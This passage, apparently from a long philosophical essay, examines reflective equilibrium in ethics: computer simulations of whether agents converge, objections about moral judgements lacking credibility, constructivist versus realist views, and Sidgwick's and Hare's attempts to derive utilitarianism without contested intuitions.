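These examples are too small to show how often such things happen. Freivogel therefore had a computer generate 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences and their negations. For each set, he drew two random collections of initial commitments, as if two people with different views were considering the same topic. This gave him 26,000 runs, all with the weights 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

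He first asked whether one starting point always leads to the same result. It may not, because the agent breaks some ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues had constructed an example in which the agent starts with five judgements. Two principles that contradict each other each imply three of these judgements, one of which they share. Neither principle has an advantage, so the agent chooses between them at random, and two people with identical judgements and weights could end up with opposite theories.

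In Freivogel's simulations, 13,621 of the 26,000 runs could reach full equilibrium, and 77% of these had only one such outcome. Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In the 2,444 pairs where each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, both agents had the same one in 648 pairs (27%).

Agents can also move closer together without reaching the same result. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if one could combine them without contradiction. Among the pairs he examined, the share that were compatible rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the initially incompatible pairs, 27% became compatible, while 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means that two sets are identical.

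Some of the rise in compatibility probably came from agents removing contradictions from their own views, which would have raised compatibility even if they had not moved towards each other. The random starting points often contained hidden contradictions, and a set that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set. Agents in full equilibrium never contradict themselves. These contradictions do not affect the similarity scores, which rose by a modest amount.

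Freivogel repeated the analysis with other weights:

| Weights (account / systematicity / faithfulness) | One starting point, only one outcome | Two starting points, same outcome | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
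| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

(The starting figures differ because each set of weights brings different pairs to full equilibrium.)

Agents with the same starting point do about equally well in every row. Agents with different starting points agree most when systematicity has the most weight, and they hardly become more similar when faithfulness has a weight of 0.25 or more. Freivogel thinks systematicity increases agreement because few theories are both simple and wide in scope, so agents looking for such a theory have few options. He says critics of reflective equilibrium often overlook this. His explanation fits the figures, but it means that the agents converge because they share a preference for simple theories. If the truth about morality is complicated, that preference could lead them to agree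 on something false.

### Does anything go?

Some critics make the more extreme objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random sets of arguments and ran the model from every possible starting point. An agent can accept, reject or have no view on each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points, excluding the agent with no views.

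He distinguished two versions of the objection. The first, that there are about as many outcomes as starting points, turned out to be false. In a typical set of arguments, about 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but with only 22 different outcomes. The number of outcomes ranged from 16 to 55 for the other weights in the table, and was highest when faithfulness weighed most.

The second version is that, for any single sentence one person can justify, someone else can justify its negation. This was true in all 30 sets of arguments. Every sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. But only 8 of 30,879 starting points had outcomes that together included every sentence and every negation.

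One can see from the formula that the second result had to come out this way. Take any sentence that does not contradict itself, and imagine an agent who starts by accepting it and everything it implies. She can make it her only principle. Her theory then fits her commitments perfectly, has only one principle and preserves everything she started with, so Z is 1 whatever the weights. For example, someone who begins with the view that it is permissible to push the man off the bridge, and who therefore rejects s4, is already in full equilibrium. Nothing in the model gives her a reason to reconsider. Meanwhile, the agent who started with three common judgements had to give one up and still scored slightly less than 1. (This does not make her position worse than the other agent's, since each score is relative to the agent's own starting point.)

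Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem. In his view, people who reach very different conclusions should doubt whether they are all really in equilibrium, and this doubt may lead them to revise their views further. But the agents in his model never learn what the others think, so his simulations do not show whether further revision would bring them together. The person who would push the man might learn that most people disagree and keep the same view, concluding that most people are squeamish.

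Another common objection is that the method is too conservative, because people who start with different views still differ after using it. The results partly support this. An agent who starts with the commitments of a full equilibrium can keep them, and the number of distinct outcomes rises with the weight given to faithfulness. But when that weight is only 0.10, agents often give up judgements they started with, as in the trolley example.

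One chapter of Freivogel and Cacean's report, *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, adds that no run ended with the lowest possible score for faithfulness. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because under the 2021 formula faithfulness falls to 0 only if the agent started with a view on every sentence and lost all of them. An agent that started with views on three of seven sentences and abandoned all three would still score about 0.82.

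### Taking cases one at a time

The agent in Beisbart and colleagues' model compares every theory and every set of commitments before making a change, which no human could do. The simulated agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) instead consider one case at a time, as philosophers usually do with thought experiments.

In this model, a case is a list of answers to five yes-or-no questions, so there are 32 possible cases. For the trolley cases, one question might be whether the agent touches the victim. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how far a case may differ from the central one and still be covered. With a tolerance of 0.2, a principle covers the central case and the five cases that differ from it in one answer.

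Each agent starts with a principle and has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move the principle's central case, change its tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. She never reclassifies a case. She is in equilibrium when she has classified every case and her principle covers exactly the cases she accepts.

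Baumgaertner and Lassiter simplified the process so that every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium. They then ran groups of ten agents, each working alone, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. When the agents started with different principles, the groups averaged close to ten equilibria, so hardly any two agents in a group agreed.

Groups that started with the same principle agreed more, but their members still diverged as they considered the cases. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave an agent another chance to change her principle differently from the others. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance stayed closer together than those who mostly moved the central case, mainly because there are only a few tolerances to choose from.

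The groups came close to full agreement only when the agents shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most and a number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would meet all these conditions. They also tried giving the agents more orderly intuitions, so that an agent would have an intuition to accept a case only if the case had a certain key feature. This helped when the agents had few intuitions, but not when they had many.

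The need for a shared order is especially awkward because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers consider cases can affect their judgments. In this simulation, the agent has the same intuition about a case whenever she meets it, but order still matters because her early classifications limit how she can change her principle later. Real inquirers may face both problems, though they could reduce the second by reconsidering earlier cases, which the simulation does not allow.

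The two models' results conflict less than they appear to, though one seems to predict growing agreement and the other growing disagreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing the models directly, since they represent different processes. They also count only identical equilibria as agreement, and Freivogel too found that agents with different starting points usually fail to reach the same one. Agents who start with the same principle can only stay together or move apart. And agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model get no reward for a simpler theory, whereas Freivogel thinks this reward is what brings his agents together.

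Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence each other. This is plausible, but the simulations don't test it, because their agents never communicate. Such influence also gives us a reason to trust the agreement only if people point out considerations that others had missed, and not if they just prefer not to stand alone.

### What the random sentences leave out

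The sentences in Freivogel's main simulations are letters with no moral content, and a random generator decides which follow from which. The simulations can therefore show how the procedure treats differences between starting points, but not whether the differences between real people would remain after it. Real starting points are also not random. People who grew up in the same society share many judgements, which should make agreement easier.

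Seven sentences are also very few compared with the more than one hundred elements in Rechnitzer's application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle. Freivogel expects that a pool of that size would produce many more ties, and therefore many more outcomes. He doubts that an informal search for equilibrium could lead everyone to a single result when even his simplified model does not. He accepts that several positions can be justified.

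The model also leaves out how strongly people hold their judgements. An agent gives up every commitment equally readily, even her conviction that a judge must not frame an innocent person. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out to keep the model simple. But someone would have to choose those weights too, and Ruth's uncertainty about harmless promise-breaking shows how much could depend on them.

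Freivogel and Cacean tested four versions of the model with many weights and starting conditions. They found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the size of the pool and the weights, and they declined to draw a general conclusion about how well it performs. Freivogel's finding that agreement grows is therefore best read as a result about small pools and the weights he tried.

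### Who chooses the weights?

Freivogel chose his main weights after searching for combinations that often lead to full equilibrium. This was reasonable because he wanted to know whether agents who follow the method successfully can still disagree, and agents who fall short of full equilibrium could not settle that question. But nearly half of his runs still failed to reach full equilibrium, and his results don't cover those runs. More importantly, the fact that certain weights often produce full equilibrium does not show that they are right for someone who wants to know whether she may divert a trolley.

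Choosing the weights is a value judgement about how to conduct an inquiry, not directly about how to treat people. A physicist makes a similar judgement when she prefers a simple law to a complicated one that fits her data slightly better. Someone could in principle choose the weights before having any moral views, but people who choose them for a moral question will usually know which weights lead to which verdict. A philosopher who is sure that the bystander may divert the trolley can build that verdict into the test by increasing the weight of faithfulness until the model produces it.

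The choice can be even more abrupt in another version of the model, which uses 1 − x in place of 1 − x². *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to Freivogel and Cacean's report, describes a boundary between weights that lead to drastically different behaviour. It lies where aA = (1 − aS) ÷ 2, which means that account and faithfulness have equal weight, since the weights add up to 1. In this version, each additional conflict lowers the score by the same amount, however many there already are. So when the agent revises her commitments, she gives up every initial judgement that conflicts with her theory if account weighs slightly more than faithfulness, and keeps them all if it weighs slightly less.

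One way to avoid tailoring the weights to a verdict is to fix them in advance, ideally using a different topic. Another is to try a range of weights and see which verdicts stay the same. Beisbart and colleagues make this easier by proving that if several sets of weights give the same highest-scoring states, so does any mixture of them. In the trolley example, the state in which the bystander may not divert the trolley scores highest at four of Freivogel's five sets of weights. But the step-by-step procedure reaches that state at only two of the five, and at the other three the agent keeps her original judgement. So someone who refuses to choose between the weights still has to decide whether to accept the highest-scoring state or the one the procedure reaches.

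## Whether agreement with one's own values justifies a theory

Suppose Ruth's principle about promises now fits all the judgements she still holds, she has considered its rivals, and she can explain every change she made. Many critics deny that this gives her any reason to think her principle is true. Defenders have answered them, but how good the answers are depends partly on what moral truth is.

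### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt's objection of 1979, which Knight quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. Making beliefs coherent makes them better justified only if some of them already had initial credibility.
2. Moral judgements have nothing to recommend them at the start except that somebody firmly believes them, and this does not make them credible.
3. So making moral judgements coherent does not make them better justified.

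Brandt held that beliefs stating observed facts are credible before anyone fits them together, unlike moral convictions. He considered a firm moral conviction "no better than fiction" and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. In 1985 he wrote that reflective equilibrium seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted by Brun, Betz and Beisbart).

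Brun accepts the first premise, and Bayes' theorem supports it. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten judgements from separate sources all fit a theory, and that each is slightly more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The ratios multiply to about 2.6, which raises an inquirer's confidence in the theory from 50% to 72%. But if each ratio is exactly 1, the product is also 1, and confidence stays at 50% however many judgements there are. The second premise is therefore the one to dispute.

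Norman Daniels replied that it is too early to demand, as Brandt does, an account of why moral judgements are reliable. He thought we should expect one only when our moral theories are further developed. We can explain why observations are reliable because we have a theory of how they come about, and nobody has a comparable theory for moral judgements. But people trusted their eyes long before anyone understood vision, and they used observations to learn how vision works.

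Daniels is right that a judgement isn't unreliable just because we lack a theory of why it would be reliable. But people who knew nothing about optics still had evidence that their eyes worked. Hunters who misjudged distances went hungry, and strangers could usually agree about where the deer was. Moral judgements have no such record of success, and an astrologer could equally ask us to wait for a theory of why horoscopes are reliable. Daniels's reply gives the defender more time to answer Brandt, but it does not show that moral judgements are credible.

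According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon emphasizes the process of reflection instead. The encyclopedia suggests that Brandt's objection works better against narrow reflective equilibrium, in which reflection changes little in a person's views. It also holds that someone who has considered every relevant argument typically has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are fragmentary and contradictory.

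This is partly right. Ruth's first judgements about harmless promise-breaking and about the piano contradicted each other, so at least one was false. Giving up the first removed the contradiction, but she may have kept the false judgement and dropped the true one. Learning more helps her choose only if good arguments tend to move her more than bad ones. Scanlon's reply therefore still needs some initial credibility, though it may lie in her ability to assess arguments rather than in her first judgements.

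Knight argues against the second premise. He says Brandt might mean either that believing a moral claim is no evidence for it or that it is not enough evidence. Against the first reading, he points out that we cannot be certain that moral subjectivism is false. Subjectivism holds that moral claims owe much or all of their truth to people believing them. If it is true, someone's belief in a claim makes the claim more likely to be true. If it is false, the belief presumably does not make the claim less likely to be true. So belief is at least weak evidence.

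The support a moral judgement gets from the fact that one holds it may be very weak. Suppose Ruth judges that a daughter may not sell a piano. She thinks there is a 5% chance that a considered judgement is true simply because she holds it, and otherwise gives this one a 50% chance of being true. Her overall confidence should then be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. Someone equally convinced that the daughter may sell the piano can do the same calculation and become 52.5% confident of the opposite.

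Knight answers the second reading by saying that weak evidence can be decisive when there is no stronger evidence, and Brandt has no observations that show what is right or wrong. That may justify Ruth in acting on her judgement when she has to choose, but it would not justify much confidence in it.

Other philosophers accept that every judgement is open to revision but treat intuitive moral judgements as foundations, which can support a theory without first getting support from it. Daniels's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jeff McMahan among those who treat them this way. If these philosophers are right, Brandt's second premise is false, but they still need an argument for treating moral judgement as Alston treated perception.

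### Where two equilibria part

In 1974 Peter Singer objected that reflective equilibrium makes the validity of a moral theory relative to the person who tests it. If a theory is valid whenever it fits someone's considered judgements after reflection, and people with different judgements end up with different theories, then utilitarianism may be valid for one person and a theory of rights for another, with no further question about which is correct. The simulations make it plausible that people with different judgements end up with different theories, since agents with different starting points usually reached different equilibria.

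Scanlon rejects the first step. He says that accepting that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium "does not even commit one to the conclusion that this person is justified". When two people reach conflicting equilibria, he thinks they should look for where they diverged. They may have started with different considered judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each point where they differed, they should ask whose decision was better and whether they now want to change their own.

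The two evaluators at the footbridge could try this. Suppose both began by judging that pushing the man is wrong and that one death is less tragic than five, and one of them later gave up the judgement about pushing. If he did so because he thought no principle could distinguish pushing the man from flipping the switch, he should look at Thomson's theory, which does distinguish them. He may then want to return to his old judgement. But if he already knew Thomson's theory and thought it contrived, each evaluator will look back at the point where they diverged and approve of their own decision, relying on the same values that led them to diverge.

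Scanlon allows that both equilibria may be equally justified, and calls this pluralism rather than relativism. Similarly, two detectives with different evidence may be justified in suspecting different people, although only one of the suspects is guilty. But the detectives can share their evidence and expect to agree more afterwards, whereas the evaluators have already shared every argument and every fact about the trolley. They differ only in which consideration they give more weight, and it is unclear why that difference should be evidence about how the man on the bridge may be treated.

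The same problem can arise when one person's judgements change over time. David Copp objected in 1985 that considered judgements are an unstable standard, because they can change when the relevant facts have not. Thomson's change of mind about the switch is an example. Knight replies that we would have reason to regret such changes if one conception of morality were indisputably better than its rivals, but none is, so people should be free to change their minds after hearing new arguments. This reply supports Thomson's right to reconsider, but does not establish whether she was closer to the truth in 1985 or in 2008.

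### A duty to kill at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the most troubling objection in 2010. They considered someone who starts with the judgement that killing at random is morally required. He may be calm, well informed and have nothing to gain, so his judgement can meet Rawls's conditions. Their argument has this shape:

1. He could follow the method without a mistake and still believe in a duty to kill at random.
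2. He would not be justified in believing this.
3. So following the method without a mistake is not enough to justify a moral belief.

A stronger filter that admits only justified judgements would exclude the killer's. But the resulting theory would then owe its justification largely to whatever justified those judgements, and we would still need to explain what that was.

One might doubt the first premise, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "cast iron commitment" to random killing, and a person who refuses to reconsider a judgement is not following the method. However, the man could be willing to reconsider and never find a reason to. In the formal model, anyone who starts with a single consistent view and everything it implies is already in equilibrium. A real person would have other judgements that count against this one. He would presumably object to being killed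 at random himself, and he may love people whom the duty would put at risk. The more such judgements he has, the harder it will be to keep the duty to kill, but the method does not guarantee that he will give it up.

According to the encyclopedia, Yuri Cath replies by questioning the second premise. It may not be unreasonable for people who start from beliefs radically different from ours to reach conclusions that seem perverse to us. We can grant that a man has reasoned as well as anyone could from where he started, and still call his conclusion false and lock him up. But if agreement with his own values can justify him in believing in a duty to kill, then the same kind of justification is little evidence that our own theory is true.

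In later work, also reported there, Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may reach unreasonable findings while apparently following scientific procedure. We would blame the scientist's starting beliefs, not science. The comparison helps only up to a point, because the creationist has to explain away fossils, which anyone can examine, while the killer has to deal only with his own and other people's moral judgements, and he largely decides how much weight to give other people's.

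A third reply is that justification does not require filtering judgements at the start. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that anyone who proposes a filter has to justify it, and that some filters assume an answer to a moral question. Ruth faced this problem when she had to decide whether to discount her grief. Beisbart and Brun would include the judgements at first, then use background theories about memory, testimony, intuition and so on to decide which to reject.

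Beisbart and Brun compare their position with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Reliabilists do not have to list the reliable processes, since psychologists and others can identify them. Similarly, they argue, a general account of justification need not say which moral intuitions are credible. *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, a direct reply to Kelly and McGrath, defends an even more permissive version, without the strong filter or Rawls's weaker one.

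The comparison with reliabilism is fair. A reliabilist thinks that a belief is justified only if the process behind it is reliable, whatever the believer thinks about it. If defenders of reflective equilibrium say the same about the killer, they can deny that he is justified. But they then concede that what distinguishes him from Ruth is how reliable their judgements are, which the method does not create.

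Suppose instead that only the killer's own background theories count. His religion may give him a theory that supports his judgement, such as that an urge to kill is a divine command. He would have to justify that theory, but Beisbart and Brun think that people justify background theories by reflective equilibrium too, perhaps together with the judgements those theories are used to assess. The killer's theory and his judgement could then support each other.

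So the replies do not show that equilibrium is sufficient for justification. They are consistent with the weaker claim that it improves a position which already has some credibility, but anyone who makes this claim needs to answer Brandt.

### Is the method empty?

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can absorb almost any criticism by treating it as one more argument for the inquirer to consider. If a critic argues that we should distrust judgements about particular cases, a defender can drop those judgements or reject the argument, and say either way that she is still following the method. Singer complained in 2005 that this makes the method "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz had argued in 1982 that it was not a method in moral philosophy, since it only advises people to be informed and consistent.

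The complaint matters because arguments about method can decide arguments about morality. For example, McPherson notes in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that if plausible general principles take priority over judgements about cases, especially outlandish cases, standard forms of consequentialism become much easier to defend, and the philosopher Frances Kamm's complicated deontological principles become much harder to defend. The two evaluators at the footbridge disagree about this priority. If a method leaves each of them to settle it by reflection, they have no common way to resolve their dispute.

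McPherson also wants a method to answer doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed, since people disagree deeply about ethics and emotion or self-interest may distort their views. He argues that these doubts pose a dilemma for Rawls, who wrote that someone who studies moral conceptions in his way should "put aside the idea of constructing a correct theory of right and wrong". If the aim is only to describe people's moral outlooks, distortion does not matter, because a psychologist can describe a distorted outlook accurately. But then Ruth learns what she thinks about promises but not whether she should keep one. If describing her outlook is a step towards finding out what is right, she still has to face the doubts.

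Scanlon concedes that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", but he sees the method's openness as a virtue because it gives principles and judgements of every kind a fair chance to compete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method also forbids deciding in advance that some class of judgements is already justified on another basis, or that some class of considered judgements should be left out. A philosopher therefore cannot begin by trusting only self-evident principles or by ignoring all verdicts about cases. The critics have proposed methods that Scanlon's rules exclude, including Brandt's proposal to test desires against the facts.

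This shows that the method has some content, but it does not answer McPherson's complaint. Scanlon's rules restrict what people may assume before they reflect. A utilitarian who concludes after years of reflection that verdicts about footbridge cases deserve no trust breaks neither rule.

Knight thinks that Raz expects too much. He argues that no method can decide between moral views without relying on someone's judgement, so the most we can hope for is a fair way of handling the judgements we have. If he is right, defenders of the method can exclude the killer only by adding a claim about which judgements are credible. Critics will dispute that claim, and most of the justification for excluding him will come from it rather than from the method. Without such a claim, anyone can use the method, including the killer.

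### What a realist needs

According to moral realism, there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If Ruth is a realist, she thinks the truth about the piano was settled before she wrote her list and would have been the same if her parents had brought her up differently. But a different upbringing might well have led her to a different conclusion. She therefore needs a reason to think her upbringing left her close enough to the truth for her to reach it by reflection.

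Knight reassures realists that they can treat reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying beliefs rather than arriving at truth. A belief Ruth holds in equilibrium may be false, but it is reasonable for her to hold it as long as nothing more plausible is available. Yet in answering Brandt, he says that a belief is justified by evidence that it is true. If that is right, a realist can't fully separate justification from truth, and has to ask what evidence of truth the method provides.

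Knight first suggests that believing something may help to make it true. This does not help Ruth, who thinks moral truths do not work that way. He also suggests that removing distortions and reflecting may bring people closer to moral facts. It may, but it may instead just make the beliefs Ruth learned as a child more consistent. To tell which it does, she needs some independent idea of how people come to know moral facts.

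A realist can say without qualification that the random killer is wrong. If he is a realist too, he will say the same about her. Both may have reasoned without mistake, and neither can use their equilibrium to show that their own starting point was right. She can call this ordinary fallibility, since any method of inquiry can lead to error. But she must then accept that a whole society could reflect faultlessly, agree completely and still believe something monstrous.

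### Street and the ideally coherent Caligula

Constructivists deny that there is such a gap between Ruth's values and the truth. They hold that moral truths depend entirely on what follows from an evaluative standpoint. Sharon Street's version is one of the best known. According to *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018), she explains constructivism in terms of the practical point of view, which is the standpoint of someone who values things, and what follows from it. On this view, a claim about what somebody ought to do is true because of the practical commitments people have as agents.

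For Street, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. The standards for this scrutiny come from what it is to value something. Suppose a woman claims to have a decisive reason to run a marathon, knows that she cannot finish it without training, and sees no reason to train. Street would say that she does not really judge that she has such a reason. Because values have implications of this kind, a person can be wrong about what she has reason to do. Ruth would be mistaken about the piano if her other values, together with the facts, implied that the daughter should sell it.

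On this view, Ruth's starting values no longer keep her from the truth about her reasons, because that truth depends on what those values imply. Testing a theory by its verdicts is therefore a sensible way to find it. Her judgements also meet Brandt's demand for initial credibility, since they are part of what makes moral claims true for her. The two evaluators at the footbridge may both be right about their own reasons, and Copp's drifting standard just reflects how those reasons change. Singer's charge of relativism, however, is a fair description of the view.

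The order in which someone reads two cases can still mislead her about what she values. And if her values support two conflicting equilibria equally well, as happened with some of the simulated agents, there may be no fact about which one she should accept.

An example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard raises a larger problem. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting values. If reasons depend on what follows from a person's values, this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people.

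Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes three responses. Kantian constructivists think no such agent could exist. Humean constructivists such as Street think he could exist and could have a reason to torture. Realists agree that he could exist but say he would be morally wrong to act on his values.

Ronald Dworkin argued that this is a good reason to be a realist. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he thought realism more plausible even if realists cannot meet Street's challenge about how evolution shaped our values, because only realism supports the conviction that torture is always wrong. His argument applies the three-line test to a theory about the nature of morality: constructivism implies that Caligula has reason to torture, this is unacceptable, so constructivism is false.

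A constructivist can argue that people who value kindness would be about as likely to recoil from Caligula whether realism or constructivism were true, so their reaction hardly favours either theory. A realist will answer that people object to Caligula's behaviour and also reject the claim that he has any reason for it, and the two theories disagree about that claim. This is a better version of Dworkin's argument, though it relies on people having trustworthy judgements about what a reason is, as well as about cruelty.

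Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture, and argues that such verdicts are easier to accept once we imagine the characters in detail. Her main example is Derek Parfit's man with future Tuesday indifference, who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational even if his preferences were consistent.

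*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) reports that Street distinguishes two ways to understand a man who doesn't care about his suffering on future Tuesdays. On one, his preferences change at midnight when Tuesday begins, and he regrets having booked an agonizing operation for that day. His earlier selves have in effect plotted to make his Tuesday self suffer. He then looks less like an otherwise normal man with one odd preference than like several people in conflict who share a body. According to the post, there is a third way to understand him, so how much the details help Street is still open to dispute.

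Almost any real Caligula would have friends, fears or a wish for admiration, and torture might frustrate enough of these to give him reason, by his own values, to stop. Other people would also have every reason to stop him, because his values do not determine their reasons. But the Caligula of the example has, by stipulation, nothing in his outlook that counts against torture, so Street must say that he is right about his reasons. She must also say that someone who does not care about a drowning child, and whose other values give him no reason to help, has no reason to pull the child out, even if he would lose nothing by doing so.

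Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* defends a Humean constructivism that gives history and relations between people a larger role in the development of morality, and adds a requirement of coherence. This requirement can expose the prejudices of people whose own values conflict, but Caligula already satisfies it.

Kantian constructivism would avoid both unwelcome results if it worked. Moral truth would depend on the standpoint of agents, so there would be no gap between the two, and torture would still be wrong for every agent. But Kantians have to show that Caligula contradicts himself. One well-known argument is that anyone who values anything must value his own capacity to choose what to value, and must therefore value the same capacity in other people. Caligula could grant the first claim and deny the second, since he may value his capacity only because it is his. If Kantians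 could rule this out, they could also answer Kelly and McGrath. The man who believes in a duty to kill at random would have contradicted himself, so he could not have followed the method without a mistake.

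## Attempts to test theories without relying on contested moral judgements

A proof that Caligula contradicts himself would refute him without assuming that cruelty is wrong. Several philosophers have looked for a similar way to test whole moral theories, without starting from verdicts about particular cases. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, started from principles that he thought people would accept once they understood them. R. M. Hare started from the logic of the word "ought", and Richard Brandt from the effect of facts on people's desires. All three arrived at some form of utilitarianism, the theory that objections from particular cases seem to damage most. Other philosophers compare theories for simplicity and explanatory power, as scientists do.

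### Sidgwick's self-evident axioms

Sidgwick distrusted judgements about particular duties because he saw sources of error in them that seem to be absent from more abstract judgements. His test therefore takes in general propositions that seem true to anyone who understands them. To count as self-evident with the highest certainty we can reach, a proposition must meet four conditions:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
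2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which should expose strong feelings and familiar opinions that only look like insights.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions that pass.
4. Nobody denies it whom we have as much reason to trust as ourselves.

Sidgwick thought that if somebody denies a moral judgement we hold, we should be neutral until we find a reason to suspect their judgement more than our own. By that rule, the two evaluators in the footbridge case should both suspend judgement about the push.

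The ordinary rules of morality fail this test. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, as long as the rule doesn't specify exactly when. But people disagree about cases like Ruth's piano, where circumstances have changed and the person who received the promise has died. If we add enough exceptions to settle every such case, the rule no longer seems self-evident.

Sidgwick thought that three more abstract principles passed:

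- Justice: if an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our cases besides our being different people.
- Prudence: the mere fact that one moment of my life comes later than another is no reason to care less about it.
- Benevolence: I am morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller or less certain.

Prudence and benevolence together suggest that we should promote the greatest good, no matter who enjoys it or when. Sidgwick argued separately that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Combining the two claims gives utilitarianism.

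Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that Sidgwick was much less strict with his own axioms than with the duty to keep promises. The axiom of benevolence could mean that other people's good always gives us a reason to act, though other duties may outweigh that reason. Kant, whom Sidgwick cited in support, could accept this, and so could someone who believes in rights, but it does not imply that the bystander should push the man. If the axiom instead means that we must always do whatever produces the most good, it does imply that he should push. But many people deny the axiom in this form, so it fails the fourth condition.

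To show agreement, Sidgwick claimed that a "plain man" would unhesitatingly say it was wrong to pursue his own happiness if doing so sacrificed someone else's greater happiness. Hurka points out that Sidgwick gave no evidence for this claim, and that Derek Parfit, who admired Sidgwick, called it "simply false". The third condition is also a problem. If prudence means that I must always do what is best for me, as Sidgwick's account of egoism requires, it contradicts the strong form of benevolence. Sidgwick acknowledged this conflict but never resolved it.

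To decide whether the strong axiom is self-evident, an evaluator has to judge whether it is right to kill one person whenever this produces slightly more good, which is the kind of judgement the axiom was supposed to replace.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend the axiom of benevolence in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They add the requirement that an intuition have no good explanation, evolutionary or otherwise, on which people would have had it whether or not it was true. They think egoism fails this requirement and universal benevolence passes, which would also resolve the conflict Sidgwick saw between the two. Even if they are right about the causes, they still rely on a moral intuition. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, makes this point about Singer's earlier suggestion that "one death is a lesser tragedy than five" might be a rational intuition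 like Sidgwick's axioms. Singer may find that claim more compelling than the judgement about pushing someone off the footbridge, but Lenman thinks Singer is then weighing one intuition against another, as his opponents do.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Sidgwick meant to offer an alternative to reflective equilibrium. Skelton (2010) reports in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that Rawls thought Sidgwick was using a version of reflective equilibrium, while Singer reads him as building on self-evident foundations.

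### Hare and the logic of "ought"

Hare wanted to use only "logic and the facts", with no moral intuitions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he starts from two claims about moral language. The first is that someone who sincerely says that an act ought to be done is prescribing it, much as if giving an instruction. The second, universalizability, is that anyone who makes a moral judgement about a situation must make the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, including those in which people have swapped places. This resembles Sidgwick's axiom of justice. The facts Hare needs are the preferences of everyone affected and how strong those preferences are.

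Hare's example is a driver who wants to move someone's bicycle so that he can park. The cyclist would mildly dislike this. Suppose the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of +4 and the cyclist's preference against has a strength of −1 (the numbers are invented). The argument then goes as follows:

1. The driver considers the judgement "I ought to move the bicycle".
2. By universalizability, he must also prescribe moving it in an imagined situation where he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's preferences.
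3. He imagines this situation fully. Hare claims that nobody can fully know what they would want in another person's place without now wanting it, equally strongly, for that situation. So the driver acquires a preference of −1 about the imagined case.
4. He needs one prescription for both situations. His +4 is stronger than his −1, so he can prescribe moving the bicycle.

If the cyclist's preference had been −6, the driver would have had to leave the bicycle alone. Either way, he reaches the verdict of preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

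Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009) that the argument runs into difficulty when a third person is involved. In his example, a lecturer would rather cycle to his office (a preference of strength +4), but two students waiting there would prefer him to drive because it is faster (−3 and −2). The total is −1, so preference utilitarianism implies that he should drive. But when he imagines being each student, he acquires two preferences about two different imagined situations. His +4 outweighs the −3 in one and the −2 in the other, and the students' preferences are never added together, so Hare's steps allow him to cycle.

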